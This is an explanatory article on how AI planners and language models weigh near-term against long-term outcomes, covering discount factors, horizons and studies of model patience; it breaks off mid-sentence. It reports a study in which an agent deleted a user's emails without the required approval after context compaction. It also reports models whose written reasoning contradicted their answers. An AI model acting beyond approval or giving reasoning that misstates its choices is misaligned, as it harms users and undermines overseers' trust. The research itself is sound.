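# How AI planning systems trade off near-term and long-term outcomes for the people they act for

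## How a planner can undervalue the future

AI systems now make decisions whose results arrive much later. A coding agent changes software that a company will have to maintain for years. A health app chooses when to prompt a patient to take a walk, and an agent running a small shop sets prices that customers will remember next month. Each system acts for a person or organisation, called its principal, and weighs early results against late ones, whether or not a designer specified the weights. If those weights differ from the principal's own, the system may make a saving today that costs the principal more next spring, or hold back money that the principal needs this week.

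*Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) traces the economic study of choices between present and future benefits to John Rae. In 1834, Rae explained how much people save by a mixture of motives, including care for their heirs, self-restraint, the uncertainty of life and the appeal of immediate pleasure. In 1937, Paul Samuelson combined these motives into a single number, the discount rate, but warned that the simplification was arbitrary. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving scores for the results, uses almost the same formula and has the same weakness, because one number stands in for many different reasons.

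### Rewards, discount factors and horizons

A reward is a number that scores the result of one step, for example a day's profit. The discount factor, written γ (gamma) and usually between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. A planner that expects the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on values the whole stream at their discounted sum:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

A planner with a discount factor γ of 0 counts only the present step, and one with γ = 1 counts every step equally. Economists usually express the same idea as a discount rate, which measures how fast outcomes lose weight over time. The factor equals 1/(1 + rate), so a rate of 5% a year gives a yearly factor of about 0.952, and a higher rate gives later outcomes less weight. Time preference is the general term for how much less (or more) an outcome counts because it comes later.

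A planner's horizon is the last moment that counts in its plan or its grade. Something usually remains at that moment, such as customers, code, a patient's health, or stock in a warehouse. The value of what remains is called the terminal value, and grading a plan only on the rewards it collects up to the horizon leaves that value out.

Discounting limits how far ahead a planner effectively looks, even when the task has no end date. With a discount factor of γ, the weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1−γ), so an endless series of rewards of 1 is worth the same as 1/(1−γ) undiscounted ones. This number of steps is called the effective horizon, and it is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Rewards beyond it still carry a bit over a third of the total weight, and other definitions place the horizon elsewhere. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* uses the point at which half the weight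 has been counted, and puts the limit for an agent with γ = 0.95 at about 10 to 20 steps. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses the point at which the remaining weight falls to a threshold the reader chooses. For γ = 0.99, the first 69 steps carry half the weight and about the first 300 carry 95%.

A small difference in γ can change which choice looks better. Suppose cutting customer service would save the shop 10 this week and lose it 1 in every later week. The discounted later losses add up to γ/(1−γ). An agent with a weekly γ of 0.9 counts them as 9 and makes the cut. An owner with a weekly γ of 0.99 counts them as 99, so by her weights the cut leaves her 89 worse off.

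Behaviour can also change abruptly as γ rises. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares a planner that gives explicit credit for gathering information with one that counts only rewards, on tasks where an agent must make several observations before it can act well. At γ = 0.9 the two behaved identically, because the effective horizon was shorter than the number of observations needed. At γ = 0.99 the information-seeking planner's success rate was 7 percentage points higher on a diagnosis task and 22 points higher on a task of choosing between uncertain payoffs. The paper reports a sharp transition between 0.95 and 0.99, values that a designer might well treat as interchangeable.

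### A step is not a day

The formula discounts outcomes by the number of steps until they occur, but principals plan in calendar time, so the length of a step matters. If one step is a day, γ = 0.99 leaves an outcome a year away with 0.99³⁶⁵ of its weight, or about 2.6%, even though 0.99 looks close to full patience. This is equivalent to an annual discount rate of more than 3,800%.

When an agent discounts the future at every step, taking more steps a day makes it undervalue the future more. With a discount factor of γ = 0.999 per step and 100 steps a day, a month is 3,000 steps, so an outcome a month away keeps 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, of its value. If an upgrade then lets the agent take 200 steps a day, the same outcome keeps only about 0.25%. The agent has become less patient over the days and months that matter to the person it serves, even though γ is unchanged.

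| Discounting | Steps per day | Effective horizon | Weight after 30 days | Weight after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 a step | 1 | 100 days | 74% | 2.6% |
| γ = 0.999 a step | 1 | 1,000 days | 97% | 69% |
| γ = 0.999 a step | 100 | 10 days | 5% | practically 0 |
| γ = 0.999 a step | 200 | 5 days | 0.25% | practically 0 |
| 5% a year (γ ≈ 0.99987 a day) | 1 | about 20 years | 99.6% | 95% |

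A γ therefore means little to a principal until someone states how long a step lasts.

### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

Multiplying by the same γ at every step is called exponential discounting. The relative weight of two outcomes then depends only on the time between them, not on how far away they are. A planner that prefers the later of two outcomes today will therefore still prefer it when the earlier one is imminent, unless it gets new information. According to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), no other form of discounting has this consistency over time.

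People often discount at a rate that falls as the delay grows. In one experiment that Frederick and colleagues review, Richard Thaler asked subjects how much money they would want later in place of $15 now. The median answers were $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after ten years, which imply annual discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. Hyperbolic discounting fits this pattern by weighting an outcome at delay D by 1/(1 + kD), which falls steeply at first and then flattens.

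The flattening can cause a preference reversal, in which a person's choice between two payments changes as they get closer. With k = 0.05 a day, 120 in a week is worth 120/1.35, or about 89, so a person prefers 100 now. If both payments are delayed by 60 days, the 100 is worth 100/4 = 25 and the 120, at 67 days, is worth 120/4.35, or about 27.6, so the person prefers the 120. They plan to wait for it, but switch to the 100 once the earlier payment is less than 15 days away. An exponential discounter cannot reverse its preference between these payments. With γ = 0.99 a day it takes the 120 in both cases, and with γ = 0.97 it takes the 100 in both.

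The evidence that people discount hyperbolically is less settled than the model's popularity suggests. Frederick and colleagues plotted discount factors from many studies, and once they excluded studies with horizons of a year or less, discount rates no longer fell as horizons lengthened. They also describe work by Daniel Read in which people discounted more in total when he split the same two years into three shorter intervals, but the rate did not fall from one interval to the next.

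Preference reversals are a problem for a system that acts on someone's behalf, whichever discount curve is right. Reinforcement learning uses exponential discounting by default, partly because it guarantees that the standard equations converge, as Fedus, Gelada and colleagues explain in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019). No single γ can then reproduce the choices of a principal whose preferences reverse. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out that a system that infers what people want from their behaviour must either assume a discount rate or fit one, and that a fitted rate may reflect the method more than what the person values. Mathematics does not determine which of a person's conflicting preferences the system should follow.

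### Discounting that nobody chose

A system can behave as if later outcomes counted less although no one set a discount factor for that purpose. Such implicit discounting has at least five routes:

- Engineers train the system with a γ that they picked for technical reasons, and the learned behaviour carries its weights.
- The reward arrives before the consequences do, as when a user rates advice at the end of a conversation and acts on it a week later.
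- The system picks each step for how good that step looks, without working out where it leads.
- The grading stops on a fixed date and gives no credit for what remains.
- The system loses the record of an earlier commitment and carries on without it.

There are good technical reasons for the first route. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) lists three uses of γ, which can express a time preference, represent the chance that the process ends at an unknown moment, and reduce the errors and noise that distant rewards add to learning. Only the first use concerns anyone's patience, so an engineer who lowers γ to stabilize training also makes the planner give less weight to the user's future, without meaning to.

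A planner that chooses one step at a time can undervalue the future even without a discount factor γ. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat step-by-step reasoning in language models as a greedy policy, one that always takes the action with the best immediate score. They prove that for any such score, there is an environment where the top-scoring action leads to no reward and another action leads to an arbitrarily large one. Keeping several candidate paths can still fail if the same local scores rank them, because the best path can be dropped at the first cut. Simulating just one step ahead can solve some environments where every purely local rule earns zero reward. These worst-case results show that the loss can be arbitrarily large, but they don't measure its typical size.

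Energy planning offers a clear example of a missing terminal value. Planners of power systems use optimisation models to decide when to fill and drain long-duration storage. *On long-duration storage, weather uncertainty and limited foresight* (2025) explains that a model with a finite end and no further restriction assigns no value to energy left after the last stage, and so empties the store. The paper counters this with a very high penalty for ending at a different level from the starting one. The penalty only crudely approximates what the stored energy would be worth afterwards, and it can bias other decisions.

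The distortion also begins before the last day. *Optimising for the long game* (2025) uses the term end effects for choices that grow more short-sighted as a model nears its horizon. The model counts the full installation cost of a plant built late in the period but only a few years of its use, so the plant looks too expensive. The same paper describes the decision horizon, the shortest planning period at which the first choice no longer depends on where the period ends. This suggests a simple way to check whether a planner's end date is affecting today's action, which is to set a later date and see whether the action changes.

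The loss of earlier commitments is a newer problem, specific to language-model agents on long tasks. Such an agent works from a context window, the limited amount of text its model can process at once. When the window fills up, the surrounding software has a model write a summary, discards the rest and continues from the summary, a procedure called compaction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until they approved. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, when prompted only to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the count to 13, so forgetting was a large part of the problem, but not all of it. In a wider set of tests,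 only 17% of such instructions remained after compaction on average. A separate component that copied the user's constraints and attached them to the summary preserved over 90%.

When an agent's conversation is compacted into a summary, early instructions can be lost, and ordinary performance scores can miss the loss entirely. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) followed agents that had to rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating. About one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. Yet for the two models with the largest context windows that compacted often enough to judge, task scores hardly changed when compaction came earlier and more often. The agent can reread its own code from disk, whereas the rules existed only in the conversation. In logs of real coding sessions,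 summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. This is discounting only loosely, since no weight shrinks smoothly with delay, but the effect on the principal is similar because her early instructions count less the longer the task runs. Counting the standing instructions that remain in each successive summary would reveal the loss.

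### Not valuing the future and not foreseeing it

Frederick and colleagues distinguish time preference from time discounting, a term they use broadly to cover any reason for caring less about a later consequence, including uncertainty. The distinction matters because an agent that gives the future full weight but forecasts it badly can act exactly like one that gives it little weight.

*Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) models a perfectly patient decision-maker who still undervalues the future. She knows that her estimates of what future events will be worth are noisy, so she adjusts each one towards the average for events of that kind. Her estimates of more distant events are noisier, so she adjusts them more. If the average is near zero, distant gains and losses both look smaller than they are. When the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay t, her estimates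 are multiplied on average by 1/(1 + αt), where α is the noise variance added per period relative to the variance of outcomes. She therefore appears to discount hyperbolically, including reversing her preferences as events get closer, even though she has no time preference.

In one example, a driver sees a pothole ahead. Swerving now would do 2 units of harm, and hitting the hole would do 4. The average pothole does 1. From a distance, her view is so poor that she gives it only a tenth of the weight in her estimate and relies on the average for the rest. Her estimate is therefore 1 + 0.1 × (4 − 1) = 1.3 on average. Because this is less than 2, she keeps her course and suffers 4 units of harm, even though she cares fully about the impact.

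Gabaix and Laibson show that when an agent has poor foresight, a researcher who fits a standard discounting model to its choices recovers a discount function that the agent does not have. More information about the agent's situation can help distinguish poor foresight from a real preference for earlier rewards. Discounting that comes from poor foresight shrinks as forecasts improve and disappears when they are perfect. They cite an experiment in which early retirement fell by four percentage points after older workers learned how much they would gain by claiming their US state pensions later. They also cite monkeys that seemed to discount by 10% a second in an abstract computer task but hardly at all when the same trade-off took the form of foraging. An AI planner can be tested in a similar way by giving it a reliable forecast of the later outcome and repeating the choice. If it still makes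 the short-sighted choice, the fault probably lies in the weight it gives to later outcomes or in its reasoning.

A third possible cause is faulty reasoning. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found that some models, when given a deadline, choose an investment that cannot pay out in time, which no discount rate can explain.

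Raising γ helps a planner that gives the future too little weight, but it can harm one that forecasts badly, because the plan then relies more on the least reliable part of the forecast. *POMRL* (2022) formalizes this point for planners that estimate their model of the world from data. It defines the best planning horizon as the one whose plan loses least when judged in the real world. With little data that horizon is short, even if the judgment gives later outcomes a lot of weight, and it lengthens as data accumulate. So a low γ may be the right setting for a system with little data, even when its principal is patient, provided that somebody raises γ as the forecasts improve.

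### When long planning pays, and when patience goes too far

Planning ahead has no advantage when all the consequences of an action arrive at once, because the greedy choice and the far-sighted choice are then the same. It helps when effects are delayed, as with maintenance or exercise, and it helps more when gains compound. A shop whose sales grow by 1% a week sells about 68% more after a year, but a planner that looks four weeks ahead counts only a 4% gain and may reject the spending that growth requires. Planning ahead also helps when mistakes are hard to undo, since a later correction cannot make up for a careless first move.

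The argument for letting a machine plan for someone is strongest when the decisions are small but matter together, and come too often for the person to attend to each one. Someone with a single large decision to make, such as one about a house or a pension, can spend a month on it. With small, frequent decisions, she is also least likely to notice if the planner weighs near-term and long-term outcomes wrongly.

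An agent can score well on its own discounted sum and still leave its principal worse off, as the shop's agent did when it cut customer service. A fair measure of whether the planning was worthwhile uses the weights the principal gives to near-term and later results. It adds up all the results with those weights, including what remains at the end, and compares the total with what a simpler rule would have earned.

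By that measure a planner can also be too patient. If savings grow by 5% a year, each year of waiting raises the present value of spending them by about 2% for a planner with a 3% discount rate, so the planner never spends them. For an owner with an 8% rate, each year of waiting lowers that value by nearly 3%. Frederick and colleagues note that economists call the extreme case the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge, and that it assumes people live forever and never tire of more. Real owners need money by particular dates. Current systems could be too patient in practice, since the language models that Rios-Sialer and colleagues measured discount the future several times less steeply than people do, though not consistently across contexts.

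Poor forecasting can also look like patience. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, if events of some kind are worth 1 on average, one that is actually worth 0.5 looks better the further away it is, because the estimate of its value moves up towards the average. A planner with this error would overestimate how good modest pleasures would be later, and so put them off.

More patience also doesn't always push a choice in the same direction. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a fork at which one branch pays 0, then 50, then −50. Its discounted value is 50γ − 50γ², which peaks at 12.5 when γ is 0.5 and falls to 0 when γ is 0 or 1. The agent takes this branch for intermediate values of γ and the other branch when γ is very low or very high. An auditor therefore cannot tell from a single choice at such a fork whether a system is more or less patient than its principal,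 and needs to give both of them several choices with different delays.

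## Language models choosing between sooner and later rewards

Psychologists measure patience by asking people to choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, then repeating the question with other amounts and delays. Economists call these decisions intertemporal choices. Since 2023 several groups have put such questions to language models, the systems behind chatbots and many AI agents, and have reached different conclusions about how patient the models are.

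### From answers to a discount rate

In 1999 Kris Kirby, Nancy Petry and Warren Bickel published results from a set of 27 such questions, the Monetary Choice Questionnaire. One of them offers $55 today or $75 in 61 days. Under hyperbolic discounting the later payment is worth 75/(1 + 61k) today, and this equals $55 when

k = (75/55 − 1)/61 ≈ 0.006 a day.

Anyone with a higher k should take the $55, and anyone with a lower k should wait. In Kirby's study, adults who did not use drugs had a k of about 0.013. A person with that rate values the $75 at about $42 today, so she takes the $55. At a k of 0.004, the $75 is worth about $60 today, so waiting is better. If a model with the lower rate chooses for the person with the higher one, it picks the $75, which is worth about $13 less to her than the $55.

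Whether this harms her depends on facts missing from the question. Waiting earns 36% in two months, so someone who can borrow $55 cheaply does better to borrow it, wait for the $75 and repay the loan, but someone with rent due tomorrow and no credit may need the $55 now.

One answer only puts a limit on k. A person who refuses to wait 61 days for the $75, but would wait a week for $85 rather than take $31 today, has a k between 0.006 and 0.25. With all 27 answers, Kirby's method takes candidate values that lie between the questions' break-even points, counts how many answers agree with each, and assigns the person the value that agrees with the most. The share of answers that agree with that value serves as a consistency score, and a low score means that no single k describes the person well.

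Other researchers treat each choice as partly random. Goli and Singh, in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023), used the formula

P(sooner) = S^(1/μ) / (S^(1/μ) + L^(1/μ)),

where S and L are the discounted values of the sooner and later options and μ measures noise. For the person above, S is 55 and L is about 42. If μ is 0.2 she takes the $55 about 80% of the time, and if μ is 1 she takes it only 57% of the time. The researcher looks for the discount rate and the μ that make the recorded answers most likely. This helps to separate an impatient chooser from an erratic one.

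### Conflicting measurements of patience

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave Kirby's questionnaire to Gemini, Claude and two small open models from Alibaba, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The Qwen models answered once as a 35-year-old with a stable job and once as a heroin user in treatment, a persona the researchers modelled on the patients in Kirby's study.

| Chooser | k per day | Answers that fit this k | Days until a reward loses half its value |
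|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, stable job | 0.0025 | 89% | 400 |
| Qwen3-4B, heroin user | 0.0041 | 85% | 244 |
| Qwen3-8B, stable job | 0.0016 | 93% | 625 |
| Qwen3-8B, heroin user | 0.0025 | 89% | 400 |
| Gemini | 0.0016 | 93% | 625 |
| Claude | 0.0016 | 93% | 625 |
| People who do not use drugs | 0.013 | 96% | 77 |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | 94% | 40 |

The models' rates are 5 to 8 times lower than those of people who do not use drugs, except for Qwen3-4B in the role of a heroin user, where the rate is 3 times lower. All of these rates imply waiting on the $55 question. Three of them are identical, at 0.0016, but the scoring method makes such matches more likely because it can return only values from a short list of candidates.

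Earlier studies found the opposite. Goli and Singh estimated GPT's annual discount rate at 172% to 195% in languages whose grammar marks the future weakly and 195% to 221% in languages that mark it strongly. They called these rates notably larger than documented ones. A year later, in *LLM economicus?* (2024), Ross, Kim and Lo had models choose between a smaller sum immediately and $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years. For each delay, they looked for the sum at which a model took the immediate money half the time, then fitted a hyperbolic curve to these points. Every model they tested discounted more steeply than people do.

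The human benchmarks differ too much for these results to show whether newer models are more patient. Kirby's k of 0.013 corresponds to an annual rate of about 475% over a full year, more than twice the rate Goli and Singh found for GPT, so the same GPT would look patient next to Kirby's subjects. This comparison is rough because it extrapolates from a questionnaire about small sums and delays of a few months, but it shows how much a model's apparent patience depends on which people it is compared with.

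A further measurement by Rios-Sialer and colleagues casts more doubt on the patience of the Qwen models. For each question they kept the immediate sum and the delay fixed, then raised and lowered the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find the exact amount at which the model changed its answer. That amount gives a value of k for each question. With the stable-job persona the results were:

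| Model and way of answering | Questions with a switch | Mean k | Median k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, one-word answer | 26 of 27 | 0.076 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning first | 10 of 27 | 0.043 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3-8B, one-word answer | 8 of 27 | 0.084 | 0.057 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | 12 of 27 | 0.086 | 0.046 |

The mean for Qwen3-4B's one-word answers is 30 times the model's value on the standard questionnaire. Even their median is above the human figure of 0.013. A researcher could therefore describe this model as much more patient than people or somewhat less patient, depending on the scoring method.

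The averages also leave out every question on which the model never switched. Extreme impatience, the researchers' explanation for a missing switch, cannot account for all of these cases. When Qwen3-8B reasoned in the role of a heroin user, it chose to wait on 22 of the original 27 questions, yet the search found a switch on only 13. Impatience can explain at most five of the 14 missing switches, because the model agreed to wait on all the other questions. In one case it agreed to wait 117 days for the same $54 that it could have had at once.

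Chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, had opposite effects on the two Qwen models. Qwen3-4B became more rigid. It kept repeating that money today gives immediate access, and for that reason it chose $31 now over $620 in a week. Qwen3-8B compared the options more carefully and switched its choice on more questions than before. When playing a heroin user, it wrote that delay would help its recovery and became very patient, although real heroin patients discount future rewards more steeply than other people do.

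The written reasoning did not reliably explain the answers. Qwen3-4B's reasoning favored taking $14 today, but its answer was "later". When the immediate offer was $47, the model gave nearly the same argument for taking it whether the later sum was $924 or $925, but chose the $47 in only one case. An auditor who read only the reasoning would have expected the model to take the immediate money in all three cases, but it did so in only one.

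### Choices with a deadline

People can reasonably prefer either $55 today or $75 in two months, so neither choice is a mistake. Adding a deadline can make one choice wrong. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in ten years. Most prompts also told the model to pick the option with the greatest benefit within a stated period, from one month to 50 years. If the period is one, two or five years, the larger sum arrives too late, so even a perfectly patient chooser should take the $20,000. The researchers varied the period, the larger sum, the order and labels of the options, and the description of the situation, which gave 960 prompts for each model.

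Most of their study concerns Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of Qwen3-4B that always answers without a separate reasoning stage. It picked the payment that came too late 47% of the time with a one-year limit, 50% with two years and 53% with five. These rates are near 50% because the model nearly always took whichever option came first. When the researchers swapped the two options, it kept its choice in at most 6% of cases.

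The original Qwen3-4B did worse. It picked the late payment 55%, 82% and 92% of the time at the same three limits, as if a longer period favoured the larger sum. A family that needed the money for a bill in two years would usually have received it too late.

Only large commercial models consistently chose the option that could deliver its reward in time. The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 did so in 95% to 100% of cases, while most open models of about 4 billion parameters or fewer scored below 50%.

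A high score can still come from a shortcut. The Claude models' choices jump almost completely from the early payment to the later one when the period reaches ten years. The researchers think the models follow a simple rule of taking the early payment for any shorter period, but a model that reasoned correctly would switch at the same point, because that is when the larger payment becomes available. Periods of 20 and 50 years provide better evidence because both payments arrive in time. For these periods, the smaller Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, began to follow the order of the options. Claude Opus 4.7 hardly did, and its choices can't be distinguished from those of a model that reasons correctly.

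The order of the options also distorted choices with no deadline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the ten-year payment 94% of the time when it was listed second and 17% when it was listed first. The model was mostly reacting to position, so its 55% average doesn't show moderate patience, even though a researcher could fit a discount rate to it. GPT-5.4 behaved more as if it were weighing money against time. It took the ten-year payment 62.5% of the time when the sum was $100,000 and every time when it was $300,000 or more.

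### Finding and changing the preference inside a model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the source of these choices inside Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The model passes text through 36 layers, each of which updates lists of numbers called activations. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the activations whether a text described a short-term or a long-term option. None of the training pairs contained words about time; one contrasted troubleshooting with building an organisation's culture. The probe was right 99.2% of the time at layer 26, while probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance.

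A probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, the researchers used activation patching, which meant running the model on two versions of a prompt and copying activations from one run into the other. In one example, the versions differed only by a sentence that set an eight-month time limit. The model chose $20,000 in six months with that sentence and $500,000 in ten years without it. Copying activations from the run with the time limit into the run without it had little effect at layer 20, but by layer 24 it completely switched the choice to the $20,000. The largest single contribution came from attention at layer 24. Attention lets a model draw on earlier parts of its text, and here it seemed to retrieve the time limit just before the model answered.

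Four methods agreed on a broad location, layers 17 to 35, which is more than half of the network. The same layers also hold unrelated information about whether earlier steps in an arithmetic problem contained errors. When the researchers repeated the patching on nine Qwen3 models, the effect of attention peaked at a similar relative depth in all of them. Patching a single attention layer restored around 90% of the original preference in the smallest models, but only about 18% to 30% in models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. The preference therefore seems to spread out as models grow, which may make it harder to monitor or adjust at a single point.

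The team then tried to change the preference directly. They subtracted the model's average activations for short-term options from those for long-term ones, which gave a direction v, and added a multiple of it while the model was running:

h ← h + αv,

where h stands for the activations at one layer and α sets the strength. At layer 22 with α = 50, the odds of the long-term answer over the short-term one rose by a factor of 3.4. The same intervention changed the model's open-ended advice. On a scale from −10 for short-term to +10 for long-term, another language model rated the advice 2.2 points higher on average, and 4.0 points lower when the researchers reversed the direction. No human raters checked these scores. At a strength of 60 the text became incoherent.

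These tests measured how far the model leaned towards long-term answers and wording, such as "future-ready" in place of urgent steps, which is different from setting a discount rate. Pushing the model towards the long term would not by itself fix its failures on the deadline test, because the early payment is the right answer when the limit is one to five years. The researchers acknowledge that their direction may include features that merely accompany long-term thinking. They built it from pairs that language models wrote, tested it on one small model, and drew their patching prompts about rewards only from finance.

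Changing one of a model's preferences can also change another. *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs* (Leng and Nguyen, 2025) found a direction in the activations of several models that tracks their attitude to risk. Pushing a model towards risk-seeking along this direction lowered its implied discount rate, making it more patient, and pushing it towards caution raised the rate. In people, by contrast, caution and patience tend to go together. A developer who made a financial assistant more cautious in this way could make it less patient too, and would not discover this by testing only its risk-taking.

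### A preference or a reaction to wording

The simplest way to change a model's patience is through its prompt. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) measured how far the choices of 12 models moved when they were told to be future-oriented or present-oriented. Each model saw eight questions in a row, each offering a choice between a payment in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier payment fell from 20 cents in the first question to 13 cents in the last. The model named the first question at which it would prefer to wait, and the researchers converted this answer into a discount factor. A model's manipulability is its average discount factor under the future-oriented prompt minus its average under the present-oriented one. The maximum is 0.33, because the discount factor can only range from 0.62 to 0.95.

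Two models that reason before answering, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, came close to the maximum. The other ten did not, and some, including GPT-4o, discounted later rewards more when told to think of the future. Grok-3 and one of Google's models gave the same answer on every trial, whatever the prompt, while GPT-4o and a small Llama model gave widely varying answers to the same question. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini were also more willing to wait in the role of a finance minister and less willing in a disaster scenario, but no model's choices varied with the country where the imagined person lived.

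High manipulability is partly good, because an assistant should respond if its user says that she is saving for a house or needs cash by Friday. It is also dangerous, since anyone else who can write into the prompt, such as a shop that wants a quick sale, can shift the assistant's choices too. The figure gives little information about very patient models. By the hyperbolic formula, any chooser with a k below about 0.0026 would wait from the second question on, so this list cannot be used to distinguish Qwen3-4B's questionnaire rate of 0.0025 from Claude's 0.0016. The sums are also tiny, and people discount small sums more steeply than large ones.

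It is also unclear whose preference such an answer expresses. When the researchers asked one model how it had reached its answer, it replied that it had no preferences and had relied on a model of how people commonly decide. A model's account of itself is weak evidence, but this one is plausible because a system trained on human writing can answer a question about money by predicting what a typical person would say. Its answers would then reflect its predictions about people, and could change if the prompt described someone else.

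Fitting a discounting curve to a model's answers assumes that the model has a consistent preference. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested more broadly whether models obey basic rules of consistent choice, for instance that a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Models did so more often when they reasoned before answering. In the time-preference tests, however, most models' choices lacked the expected pattern, and the fitted results looked inconsistent with any normal form of discounting. A fitting program will still produce a discount rate from such data, but the rate will not predict the model's next choice.

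Findings about how GPT-4o chooses between sooner and later rewards can depend heavily on the method. Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), found that its choices followed a hyperbolic curve, whereas Mazyaki and colleagues likened its scattered answers to the output of a random number generator. Both results can be true, because the two studies asked their questions in different ways, and averages over many questions can lie on a smooth curve even when single answers are erratic. For someone who relies on one answer from an assistant, the scatter matters more than the shape of the average.

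Some evidence also suggests a stable preference. On Kirby's questionnaire, a single discount rate, k, accounted for 85% to 93% of the models' answers. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 took the ten-year payment about 96% of the time when there was no deadline, and changing the order of the options made little difference. Activation patching and steering also show that the model's internal activations influence these choices in a regular way. The models seem to have real tendencies that hold within one format but often fail to carry over to another, so a discount rate from a single questionnaire is a poor guide to how a model will choose for its user.

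A better audit would ask about the same trade-off in several ways and report how much the answers vary. *EconEvals* (2025) does part of this. Its prompts tell the model that it is choosing for a user, who can have $100 now or a larger sum later. The benchmark derives the annual interest rate that best fits the answers and a reliability score that shows how far the answers depart from that rate. A separate test states the user's rate and checks whether the model applies it. For example, $100 now is worth $105.13 in a year at a continuously compounded rate of 5%, and $134.99 at 30%. If the later sum is $120 in a year, the model should therefore choose the $120 for a user whose rate is 5% and the $100 for a user whose rate is 30%. A model that makes the same choice for both is not following one user's instructions.

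### From answers to actions

An agent at work has to identify its options, estimate what each will lead to, and then act many times in a row. It rarely gets a simple choice between two sums on two dates. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the US Federal Reserve Board, uses a task closer to an agent's actual work. Models play an unemployed worker who receives job offers one after another and must accept or reject each of them. The task is based on the McCall model, a standard economic model of job search.

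In the simplest version of that model, a worker who accepts an offer keeps the job for good, and one who rejects it waits for the next. The best strategy is to accept any wage above a certain threshold, and more patient workers have higher thresholds. Suppose that wages are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 and that the unemployed receive nothing. The threshold w then satisfies

w = γ/(1−γ) × (100 − w)²/200.

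The left side is the wage that the worker gives up by waiting one more period. On the right, (100 − w)²/200 is the average amount by which the next offer improves on w, counting worse offers as zero, and γ/(1−γ) is the discounted value of receiving that improvement in every later period. The threshold is about 27 for γ = 0.5, 63 for γ = 0.9, and 87 for γ = 0.99. A researcher can infer a model's γ from which offers it accepts. If the model accepts a wage of 65 but turns down 80 in the same circumstances, no single value of γ explains both choices.

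Cook and colleagues recovered discount factors in this way. However, the models' choices in the job search were harder to explain by a consistent preference than their choices in a simpler task of dividing money, and the preferences were more fragile. Interventions that reliably changed behaviour in the simpler task also worked less well in the job search. If this holds more generally, single questions will make a model's patience look more stable than it is in use, and a correction that works on a questionnaire may fail when the model has to act over time.

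There are good reasons to expect a model's answers on a questionnaire to differ from its choices at work. A questionnaire gives the later reward and its date, so it doesn't show whether the agent would have foreseen that reward itself. A patient agent with poor foresight can act like an impatient one. An agent at work may also lose track of time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues point to research in which language models fail to keep to real-time deadlines but cope when the task counts time in turns. An agent that doesn't know how many days have passed can't apply a daily discount rate, whatever it answers on a questionnaire.

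The questionnaire studies don't test whether a model's answers predict how it acts in a long task. Rios-Sialer and colleagues write that time preference matters most when a model acts over many turns, but all their experiments are single exchanges. Mazyaki and colleagues leave longer interactions to future research. Researchers could test the link directly by measuring several models' discount rates with a questionnaire, then giving the same models a long task where the best plan for each level of patience is known. If the models that waited for the $75 also invested more in the long task, the questionnaire would have some predictive value.

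## Agents trained with a discount factor or choosing one step at a time

An agent may make thirty tool calls in a row, and how it chooses them depends heavily on how it was trained to use tools. That training can include a discount factor, which gives a slow success less credit than a quick one. Even without a discount, an agent can be short-sighted if it picks whichever action looks best at each step, which can lead to a dead end several steps later.

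### How training gives credit to a turn

Suppose a user asks an agent to move her wake-up alarm earlier and switch off her other alarms. In each turn, the agent writes a command, the software runs it, and the agent reads the result. The attempt ends when the agent declares the job done or reaches the turn limit. Automatic checks then set a reward R, which is 1 if every alarm is set correctly and 0 otherwise. Developers have the agent try the same task several times, then adjust the model to make actions from the better attempts more likely.

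A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), gives each attempt the score

A = (R − the group's average R) / (the group's standard deviation of R).

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success scores about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Every turn in an attempt gets the same score, whether it fixed an alarm or did nothing useful. If all eight attempts fail or all succeed, the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

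Developers can instead give each turn its own credit, and this is where a discount factor comes in. In an attempt of T turns, the credit for turn t is

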